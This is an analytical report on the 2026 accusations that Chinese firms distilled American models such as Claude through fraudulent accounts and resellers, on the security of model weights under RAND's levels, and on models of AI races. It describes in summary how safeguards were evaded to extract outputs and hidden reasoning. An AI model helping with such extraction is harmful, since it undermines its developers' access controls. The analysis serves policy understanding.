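The largest claims of copying concern model outputs. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a request and the model's answer. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers.

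Anthropic later named Alibaba as well. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October report by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by Eric Schmidt, collects the figures. It attributes more than 28.8 million exchanges to operators affiliated with Alibaba, through almost 25,000 accounts, between 22 April and 5 June 2026, or about 640,000 a day.

| Company accused | Exchanges with Claude | Skills targeted, according to Anthropic |
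|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, replies that avoid censored topics |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, use of software tools, coding, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, use of software tools |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |

SCSP gives a total of 44.8 million exchanges, but the four figures add up to 45.35 million, probably because Anthropic rounded the total for the first three companies down to 16 million. DeepSeek, whose success had alarmed Americans most, accounted for less than 1% of the February total. It may have relied more on other companies' models.

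Anthropic caught MiniMax copying Claude before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A company that can do this can start collecting data from a new American model within a day of its release, although it still has to train on that data.

In September Anthropic reported a far higher count of nearly 200 million exchanges, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The two counts don't cover the same companies, and better detection would also have raised the number, so they don't show that copying increased twelvefold since February.

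OpenAI made similar accusations in February, when it told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' outputs, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), OpenAI said later in the year that it had disrupted an attempt to extract "protected reasoning", and it linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot. Many models work through a problem step by step before they answer, and developers hide much of this reasoning partly because it makes good training material. Public reports of OpenAI's accusations don't include the number of exchanges or accounts involved, so the scale of the activity is hard to judge.

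### The government's accusations

On 23 April 2026 the White House took up the companies' complaint in a memorandum by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. He accused foreign entities, mostly based in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* quotes him as saying they used tens of thousands of proxy accounts. He also argued that distillation let foreign companies release models that appeared to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

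The State Department then told American diplomats to raise the matter with foreign governments. TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation* reports that the department's cable mentioned DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In July Kratsios accused Moonshot of taking proprietary functions from Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's newest model.

The most detailed accusation came on 8 September from the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Their joint advisory accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) of extracting billions of tokens, the fragments of words that models process, from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* describes the allegations against each company, including that Alibaba copied Claude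 and GPT-5 to improve its Qwen models and that Z.AI took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus.

The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement", but a count of exchanges cannot establish how much copying contributes.

The U.S. agencies were more careful about the Chinese government's role, writing only that the copying took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". A government can be aware of what its companies do without having ordered it, and SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the advisory offers no direct evidence of state direction.

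Release dates limit how much the alleged copying could have helped some of these models. According to SecureWorld, the advisory links DeepSeek's copying to the training of V3 and R1, and lists Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4 among the models DeepSeek targeted. But DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before any of those three American models came out, so they could have contributed only to later DeepSeek models or to the updated versions of V3 and R1. The advisory also claims that Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out 37 days before K3, so its outputs could have influenced only the last few weeks of K3's training. These dates do not refute the accusation of copying in either case.

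### How strong is the evidence of distillation?

Anthropic expressed "high confidence" in all three attributions, which it based on more than suspicious traffic. It said it had traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. In some cases, other companies had seen the same people active on their systems.

But Anthropic has not published the underlying records, and SCSP warns that nobody has independently verified the counts. The counts could be too high if they include requests from ordinary customers, which the intermediaries mixed with requests meant for training. They could also be too low, because Anthropic can count only the copying it detects.

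The government's advisory is only partly independent of the companies' own accounts. It repeats a detail that Anthropic had published in February, that MiniMax switched models within 24 hours. The agencies may have secret evidence of their own, but the public can't tell how much of the advisory comes from the companies.

Reuters provides better independent evidence that Chinese organisations use American outputs for training. Its journalists reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Their report, carried by The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, says distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. According to the documents, researchers used American models to answer questions and write code, and companies built software to automate the process.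 This makes the general accusation more believable, but it doesn't confirm Anthropic's counts or show that all six companies did what the agencies allege.

Anthropic would profit from US government restrictions on the companies it accuses. It also used its February disclosure to argue for export controls, claiming that Chinese companies' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on copied capabilities. These interests are a reason to check Anthropic's records, but they aren't evidence that it invented them. Falsely accusing named employees would be risky, especially when OpenAI and the government could contradict the accusation.

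China has rejected the accusations. PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns* reports that the Chinese embassy called the April memorandum "pure slander". In September an embassy spokesman described the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's questions. Moonshot told Chinese media that Kimi K3 had improved because of changes to its architecture, not distillation. That explanation could be true even if Moonshot had collected millions of Claude's answers.

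An independent auditor could settle much of the factual dispute by examining Anthropic's account records under an agreement to keep customers' data and the company's detection methods confidential. The Chinese companies could also let an auditor inspect their training data. Neither side has announced such an arrangement.

### Is distillation theft?

Distillation itself is legal and common, so the dispute is only about the adversarial kind.

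Breaking a provider's terms is a breach of contract, which is not the same as theft. Copyright may not help the developers much, because American law protects only works with a human author. A company therefore probably has no copyright in most of what its model writes. Trade-secret law covers secrets obtained by deception, but a developer would struggle to argue that an answer is secret after selling it to a customer. It would have a stronger case over hidden reasoning, which it tries not to show anyone.

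American and Chinese officials also disagree about when distillation counts as theft. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. According to an American official cited by Reuters, they said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, but they made no firm commitments. That month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against companies that "cross the line into IP theft" through distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) noted in mid-October that the United States had not yet put any company on its main trade blacklist for distillation.

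Critics also accuse the American developers of hypocrisy for training their own models on other people's writing without permission. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't affect the size of the American lead. If copied outputs improve a Chinese model, the lead shrinks whether or not a court would call the copying theft.

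### Has a state stolen frontier weights?

By December 2026 no developer or government had publicly confirmed that a state had stolen a frontier model's weights. The American agencies had strong reason to list serious losses in their September advisory, but it was about model outputs.

Weights have leaked in other ways. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to its first LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had posted the weights on a public forum. Meta could not get them back, and hobbyists were soon running versions of the model on their own computers. The leak showed how quickly a developer can lose control of weights once a single outsider shares them, although LLaMA was not the best model of its time and no state was known to be involved.

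A hacker also broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and stole details of the company's technology from employees' discussions. The New York Times, which revealed the breach in July 2024, reported that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models. The company's executives believed he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. They told their staff about the breach but did not tell the public or the FBI.

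The public would probably not have heard of this breach without the newspaper's sources, so the lack of a confirmed theft of model weights is only weak evidence that none has happened. A developer might not notice that someone had copied its weights, or might keep quiet to protect its reputation. A government might keep the theft secret to protect an investigation. Discovery can also take years. The British arrested Klaus Fuchs in February 1950, more than five years after he arrived at Los Alamos.

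The absence of public reports that a state has stolen frontier weights is strong evidence against a theft only if a theft would usually become public. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a state has stolen frontier weights, and a 30% chance that any such theft would have become public by now. Hearing of no theft should lower the first figure only to about 15%, because 0.2 × 0.7 / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8) is about 0.15. If a theft had an 80% chance of becoming public, hearing of none would lower it to about 5%. The 20%, 30% and 80% figures are invented for illustration.

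The chance of discovery also depends on what the thief does with the model. If a Chinese company sold access to a copy of Claude under another name, Anthropic could compare its answers with the original's and would probably recognise it. Released Chinese models have also stayed months behind the American frontier, which would be unlikely if their developers were simply running stolen weights. An intelligence agency that ran a stolen model in its own data centre would leave no such evidence. The public record is therefore a fairly good reason to doubt that a Chinese company has released a stolen frontier model, but it is weak evidence against a state having one in secret.

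### RAND's security levels

A developer's defences also indicate how likely a theft is. In 2024 RAND, the American research organisation, published a report on securing AI model weights that identified 38 ways to steal them, from exploiting software flaws to bribing or threatening employees. The report also defined five security levels, based on the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop.

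| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal group or insider | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agency, in a standard operation | A hundred specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
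| SL5 | The most capable states, in a top-priority operation | A thousand specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

The step from SL3 to SL4 is the large one for national planning, because at SL4 the attacker is a capable state. A ten-million-dollar attack costs little compared with training a frontier model, so a state that expects to succeed has an obvious motive to try. RAND judged that SL5 was impossible to achieve at the time and would probably require help from the national security community.

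Public evidence of how well developers are protected is thin, and much of it comes from the developers. *AI 2027*, a scenario published by a group of forecasters in April 2025, put its fictional leading American company at SL2 on RAND's scale, with SL3 in progress and protection against states still far off. This was an informed guess, not the result of an inspection. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger protections for its weights, but said they were not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or state programmes that specifically targeted the company. That roughly corresponds to a level below SL4, although Anthropic did not use RAND's scale to define it.

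Anthropic's defences may have improved since then. But in 2026 the company delayed training its next model, partly to secure its weights, so it probably did not think they were already safe enough.

A developer rated highly for protecting its weights would still have other secrets exposed. It can keep weights on a small number of closely guarded machines and let very few people copy them. It can't do the same with training methods, because hundreds of researchers need to discuss them every day. Outputs are even harder to protect, because customers pay to receive them.

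## How much of China's progress in AI does copying explain?

Several Chinese companies have probably trained their models on large amounts of output from American models. How much this has helped them is much less clear. The best-known estimate is that copying saves China about six and a half months, so without it Chinese models would be about 13 months behind the frontier instead of six or seven. But the estimate depends heavily on how one compares the two sides' computing power, and other reasonable figures reduce the saving to about a month.

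### What a student model learns from its teacher

In distillation, a developer sends questions to a strong model, the teacher, and trains another model, the student, to produce the same replies. Each example adjusts the student's weights slightly, making it more likely to answer a similar question the way the teacher did. If the teacher's reasoning is visible, the student learns the intermediate steps too. If the examples show the teacher completing a task, such as repairing a program, the student learns which files to open, which tests to run and in what order.

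*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (The Standard, 2026) gives a small example from the Reuters review of Chinese documents. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal was getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

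A teacher model can also help without supplying answers to imitate. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains that developers use American models to remove errors from training data and to grade a student model's own attempts. Grading matters in reinforcement learning, where a model tries a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. A simple program can check a sum, but it takes a capable model to judge whether a student has correctly rewritten a large program in another language.

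The clearest public experiments come from DeepSeek, which used its R1 model to train smaller Qwen models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares the results on AIME (competition mathematics), MATH (mostly easier problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science):

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
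| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept most of the teacher's score on MATH but little more than a third on AIME. Its GPQA result is even worse than the percentage suggests, because guessing on the test's four-option questions would score 25%. Small models evidently learn routine methods much more easily than hard reasoning or specialist knowledge. The gains can still be large. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* cites a July 2026 study in which 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's most powerful model raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%.

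Epoch AI estimates that distillation can cut the computing needed to reach a given level of performance several-fold, but calls the evidence weak. On the MATH benchmark, the reduction was more than a hundredfold by some comparisons, but on the GPQA benchmark it was only several-fold. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it doesn't explain the whole result. OpenAI's "mini" models, distilled from its own larger ones, come close to the originals on many tests but often recall facts less well.

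These experiments mostly compress a large model into a smaller one. Moonshot and DeepSeek are instead trying to bring their own very large models close to the American frontier. A student model that already solves most of what its teacher can solve learns less from each answer, so Kimi K3 may not gain as much as a small Qwen model did.

A student model also learns little about subjects that its teacher model won't answer questions about. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, and The Decoder suggests that this may be why Kimi K3 did so much worse at hacking than on general tests. That is plausible, but Moonshot published no results on hacking, so it may have cared less about that skill.

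### How far behind would China be without copying?

China's lag is about seven months on Epoch's index. Without copying, Chinese companies would have replaced the copied training data with something else, so any estimate of what the lag would have been depends on assumptions about what they would have done instead.

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that Chinese companies had good alternatives to copying American models. American developers pay firms such as Scale and Mercor to hire doctors, mathematicians and other experts, who solve problems and write down their reasoning. China has plenty of experts who could do the same work, but on this view its companies use American models because they are cheaper and less trouble. CNAS thinks China's industry for supplying such data is underdeveloped, which would make American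 outputs harder to replace. Copying would then save a good deal of time, whereas if the essay is right it mainly saves money.

The answer also depends on whether the comparison is with a company that never copied or one that stops copying today. Without any copying, the company would have had to build its earlier models differently. If it stopped today, it would keep those models and could go on learning from other Chinese companies' open-weight models, some of which already contain what their developers learned from American models.

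### The case that copying is central

In their September advisory, the American security agencies inferred from the scale of the campaigns that distillation was central to the Chinese companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop. CNAS argues this more strongly, saying that for technically capable companies in a fiercely competitive market, investing so much in a technique that did not pay off would be "a remarkable strategic error".

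This is good evidence that distillation is worth its cost, but that cost may be low. The agencies also accused the companies of saving money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). At that price, a company would buy the training data even if it saved only a few weeks.

Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute estimates that the 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported in February contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that distilling DeepSeek-R1 would take about 4 billion. At the same average length, DeepSeek's share of 150,000 exchanges would come to between 1.4 and 3.8 billion tokens. A dataset of that size could have been useful, although people who think copying is secondary often point to how small DeepSeek's share was.

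The timing of Chinese releases is weaker evidence. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* observes that Chinese equivalents tend to appear four to six months after a new kind of American model. The same pattern would appear if Chinese companies copied only the ideas. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. Several companies also built reasoning models within months of o1, though some may have trained on its outputs too.

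Chinese models have done better on public tests than on held-out ones, as DeepSeek V4 Pro did in programming, but this gap is also hard to interpret. Distillation could cause it if developers mostly ask the teacher model questions that resemble well-known tests. But tuning a model to those tests would have the same effect and requires no American outputs. CNAS, which wants action against distillation, accepts that the uneven scores fit equally well with Chinese companies concentrating on the skills that make money. Some Chinese models also identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT, but a model could learn to do this from the large amount of text from both on the internet, without anyone deliberately distilling either.

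### The case that copying is secondary

Kyle Chan, in written testimony to the House Select Committee on China, called the distillation campaigns serious but said they "do not fully explain" Chinese progress. He pointed to innovations that American researchers recognise and to the large share of Chinese researchers at leading AI conferences. DeepSeek, for example, developed multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs to generate an answer. It also developed GRPO, a less compute-intensive form of reinforcement learning that scores each answer against others to the same question.

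These inventions are good evidence of skill, but they explain less about why the lag is small. DeepSeek published both, so American companies could use them too. If a new method doubles what every developer gets from its chips, a company with ten times as many chips still has ten times the effective computing power. Epoch AI makes this point about innovation generally and adds that richer companies can run more experiments and pay higher salaries. It sees little reason to expect Chinese companies to invent faster than American ones. But Chinese companies don't need to invent faster to stay seven months behind, because strong researchers can reconstruct an American method after it appears, and American openness helps them.

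The Zyphra researcher's main argument is that distilled examples help modern models learn to reason mostly as "cold-start" data. They raise a model to the point where it solves some problems and reinforcement learning can take over. After that, the model trains on its own attempts, and the hard part is building varied tasks and graders that it cannot cheat. DeepSeek has already shown that a model can learn to reason without distilled examples. Alongside R1, it trained a version using reinforcement learning alone, although the process was less efficient and the results somewhat odd.

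This argument is persuasive for mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but less so for long programming jobs, where the student model may need a strong model to grade its work. Anthropic accused DeepSeek of using Claude for such grading. CNAS also points out that a model that starts out better can solve harder problems during reinforcement learning, so its advantage can grow. Cutting off the outputs of American models would probably slow this kind of training but not stop it.

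### American chips as a rival explanation

Chinese companies also rely on American hardware. 80,000 Hours reports that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China but has only about 16 times as much available. By the end of 2027, American chips will supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power.

Chinese companies buy some of these chips legally. In 2026 they bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fell just under the limits in the export rules. They also obtain smuggled chips, and one network moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth. Their largest source is renting chips, mostly in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months.

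DeepSeek's V4 suggests that chips can hold a company back even when it has access to the outputs of American models. *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026) reports that DeepSeek tried to train V4 on Huawei's Ascend chips, failed and returned to Nvidia's, which significantly delayed the release. Chips have to exchange data constantly during training, and Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that Huawei's network had less than half the capacity of Nvidia's. American officials claim that DeepSeek used smuggled Nvidia chips for V4. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* notes that DeepSeek's report does not name the chips, and that the company admitted it had too few chips to offer V4 Pro to most customers.

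Chips and copying partly depend on each other. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that a student model needs computing power to learn from the answers it has collected. If a company relies on both, losing either could delay it by several months. The months credited to chips and those credited to copying may therefore add up to more than the total that needs explaining.

### Estimates in months

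The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has made the most detailed estimate of how much distillation shortens the American lead. As ChinaTalk describes it, IFP starts from the 16-fold gap in computing power between the leading American and Chinese developers, counting the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have risen with computing power in the past, a gap of that size should produce a lead of about 13 months. IFP then uses evidence such as the R1 experiments to estimate that distillation shortens this lead by about 6.5 months.

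If every doubling of computing power saves the same amount of time, this implies 3.25 months per doubling, because a factor of 16 is four doublings. The 6.5 months saved by distillation then equal two doublings, which is why 80,000 Hours compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. Two-thirds of these companies' chips are American, and by the same rule losing them would set the companies back about five months, so American chips would be worth nearly as much to China as the outputs of American models.

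The size of the computing gap makes a large difference to the result. Epoch AI generally assumes a gap of about ten between the frontier companies and their poorer rivals. A Federal Reserve analysis cited in Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* gave the United States 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China 14%, a ratio of just over five. Applying IFP's 3.25 months per doubling to each ratio gives:

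| Computing gap | Expected lead | Left to explain if the real lag is 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 16 times (IFP) | 13 months | 6 months |
| 10 times (Epoch AI) | 11 months | 4 months |
| 5.3 times (Federal Reserve) | 8 months | 1 month |

The three ratios measure different things, and IFP's is probably the most relevant because it compares the leading developers directly. But distillation can explain only part of whatever is left, since borrowed ideas, good engineering and other ways of following the leader also contribute. ChinaTalk also estimates that the real American lead is about two months longer than the public one, because American companies hold models back. If the real lag is nine months, even IFP's 13 months would leave only four to explain, and the estimated 6.5-month saving would be too large.

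The value of a doubling is uncertain as well. If the computing needed to reach a known level falls by a factor of *f* each year, a follower with 1/*R* of the leader's computing power needs

12 × ln *R* / ln *f* months

to catch up, assuming that its own computing power stays constant. IFP's 13 months corresponds to a fall of about 13-fold a year. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, proposes a much faster fall, of about 60-fold. A follower with a sixteenth of the leader's computing power would then be only eight months behind, which is close to China's actual lag. A commenter objected that the result rests mainly on a few models, such as Llama 3.1 and Grok 3, whose developers had used unusually large amounts of computing to make up for inefficient methods. The rate may also include savings from distillation itself, so one can't treat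 it as progress that would have happened without copying.

Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation. Hindustan Times puts the present gap at three to six months, so distillation would save China slightly less than that. This is broadly in line with IFP's figure, but the newspaper does not explain how Khan reached his estimate.

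None of these estimates is reliable enough to base plans on. According to CNAS, training the same Chinese model twice, once with the distilled data and once without, would answer the question. But outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Even Just Security's article, which calls for sanctions on the companies, says outsiders can hardly measure how much a campaign improved a model.

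American countermeasures might provide an easier test. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. If China's progress depends heavily on copying, Chinese models released some months later should fall noticeably further behind. But the US government tightened the rules on chips at about the same time, so researchers couldn't tell from a wider gap alone which measure had caused it.

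A narrow gap would not prove that copying was unimportant either, because the defences are incomplete. Researchers have trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and other models improved greatly when trained on the reconstructions. Developers also cannot hide most of what a model does on a customer's own computer, such as editing files and running tests. Chinese companies could record these actions and use the records to train programming models.

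### Can a copier overtake?

A company that only copies is always late, as the Soviets were with IBM's computers. If it takes one month to collect a model's answers and three to train on them, the copy appears four months after the original, and the leader may well have released something better by then. A company can shorten this delay by adding the new answers to a model it is already training, as MiniMax apparently did, but it still can't copy a model it has no access to.

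Chinese companies that distill American models could still surpass them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent claimed in September that because the Chinese distill, "they can never get ahead of us", according to AP. This would be true if they did nothing else. But a model that starts by imitating another can surpass it through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems rather than for resembling the original. A Chinese company could also catch up by copying and then move ahead with a new method of its own.

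Reinforcement learning and related techniques take a great deal of computing power at the frontier. American companies now devote more than half of theirs to these techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, Hindustan Times reports. Copying lets Chinese companies avoid part of this computation while they are behind, but they would have to do it themselves to get ahead. Researchers at Chinese laboratories also suspect that models that build their own successors will need sophisticated infrastructure, which companies that rely on distillation won't have.

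If American companies released each model six months later than planned, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer for new models to copy, and ChinaTalk expects the gap to change little. If the Americans stopped improving their models altogether, Chinese companies could get close to the last release by copying, and would then advance only as fast as their own research and chips allowed. That would be slower than they advance now, but fast enough to overtake the Americans.

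Some Chinese executives worry about depending on the leader. In 2024 Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, said that China would "forever be a follower" if it did not move from imitation to originality. In July 2026 Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to the Chinese outlet LatePost, he said that distillation could at best keep closing the gap and that it would be difficult to truly surpass the leader that way. Another reported motive, according to AI Under Heaven, was to avoid angering the White House.

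Zhang acknowledged that giving up distillation was causing ByteDance to fall behind. This is some of the best evidence that copying matters, because he could see the company's results and had little reason to exaggerate the harm from his own decision. But he did not say how many months it had lost, and ByteDance has other income to support it while it tries to become self-sufficient, which some of its Chinese rivals lack.

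## How should doubt about a lead change what states and firms do?

An AI developer can stop for six months and still be ahead if it leads every rival by a year, but not if it leads by only four months, and it may not know how large its lead is. Scholars have modelled how this kind of doubt affects technology races and wars. In one well-known model, everyone is safest when nobody knows who is ahead, so learning more does not always help.

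### When is a lead decisive?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that a lead of a few months could give one AI project a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough of an advantage to dominate the world. Whether it does depends on how long the lead is compared with the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A project with a three-month lead would finish a week-long takeoff before the second project began, but if the takeoff lasted ten years, several projects would go through it together and the lead would matter little.

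To judge how large a lead might be, Bostrom listed the years in which countries acquired six strategic technologies. The United States and the Soviet Union were the first two countries to acquire each one.

| Technology | United States | Soviet Union | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 1945 | 1949 | 4 years |
| Fusion bomb | 1952 | 1953 | 9 months |
| Satellite launch | 1958 | 1957 | 4 months |
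| Human spaceflight | 1961 | 1961 | 3 weeks |
| Intercontinental missile | 1959 | 1960 | About 1 year |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | 1970 | 1975 | About 5 years |

Some of these gaps depend on which milestone is used. The first American in space made a 15-minute suborbital flight, and no American orbited the Earth until ten months after the first Soviet cosmonaut did. The Soviets tested an intercontinental missile before the Americans did, although Bostrom's dates put the Americans first.

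None of these leads brought world domination. During its four-year monopoly the United States had few atomic bombs, about nine in 1946 and 50 in 1948. It also chose not to use them against the Soviet Union, for ethical and political reasons emphasised in *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*. A government that got far ahead in AI might face similar limits, since armies take time to test new technology and adapt their plans to it.

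AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, a 2019 essay by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, sets out another common objection to Bostrom. According to this objection, one project is unlikely to out-invent the rest of the world. Progress will probably be gradual, trade and theft will spread it, and weaker powers will combine against the leader. Kokotajlo replies that even gradual progress could produce a decisive advantage if it became fast enough. If progress were ten times as fast as it is today, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the current pace.

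*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes how a small lead could grow quickly once one side automates AI research, because its systems could improve their successors. Mistakes about the lead would then matter more. If progress were ten times as fast as today, a leader that misjudged its lead by three months would be wrong by two and a half years of present-day progress.

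### Does more knowledge make a race safer?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams can go faster by neglecting safety. Each team has a capability *x*, equally likely to be anything from 0 to μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, *x* − *s*, builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

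A team gets 1 point if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, capability matters more than skimping on safety, because teams can differ in capability by more than a team could gain by abandoning safety.

Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it, given what the others do. With two teams, the results depend on what they know:

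- If neither team knows any capabilities, both choose *s* = μ / 2*e*.
- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses *s* = *x* / (1 + *e*).
- If both capabilities are public, the stronger team chooses *s* = Δ / *e*, where Δ is its lead in capability.

In each case, a result above 1 means full safety.

Suppose that capabilities are public, enmity is at its maximum and the stronger team leads by 0.4. The weaker team abandons safety altogether. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, the highest at which it can still win, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. A larger lead would have allowed a higher safety level.

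Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the following chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity *e* | Importance of capability μ | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

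Complete ignorance is safest in every row of the table, because a team that knows nothing, even about itself, cannot tell whether cutting corners would help. Public knowledge is usually the most dangerous when capability matters a lot, because the teams may discover that they are almost level. If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team wins only when its rival is weak too. The exception is the race with low enmity and μ = 1, where public knowledge lowers the risk from 56% to 42%.

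Armstrong and colleagues argued that a team might not know its own capability, because organisations knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. That was a reasonable description of 2013, but it is a much poorer fit for companies that now release a new model every few months.

The three cases also leave out false beliefs, which are the main danger with an assumed lead. In the earlier race, the real lead is 0.4 and the rival has abandoned safety. A leader that believes its lead is only 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.2 and wins, with an 80% chance of disaster. A leader that believes its lead is 0.6 chooses a safety level of 0.6 and loses to the reckless rival, so disaster is certain. Both errors are worse than an accurate estimate, which carries a 60% risk, but overestimating the lead is the worse of the two.

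Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, changed one assumption and got a different answer about public knowledge. In the original model the highest score always wins. In theirs luck also matters, and a state whose score is *k*₁ beats a rival whose score is *k*₂ with probability

σ(*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂)),

where σ is the same S-shaped function that CAISI uses to compare AI models. They call *m* the decisiveness of the race. A state that is 0.2 ahead has a 55% chance of winning if *m* is 1, 77% if *m* is 6 and 98% if *m* is 20.

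The more luck affects a race, the less a state gains by cutting safety. In a level race, a state that cuts its safety by 0.1 raises its chance of winning from 50% to 88% if *m* is 20, but only to 55% if *m* is 2, where luck matters more. States that know they are level respond most strongly to this change, because a small difference in score matters most in a close race. States that cannot see their rival respond less. In the main example, with enmity of 0.9 and μ of 1.44, public knowledge is therefore more dangerous than private knowledge when *m* is above 6 and safer when it is below. Nobody knows how to measure *m* for a real race, so the number 6 has no practical use, but it is useful to know that luck can change which kind of knowledge is safer.

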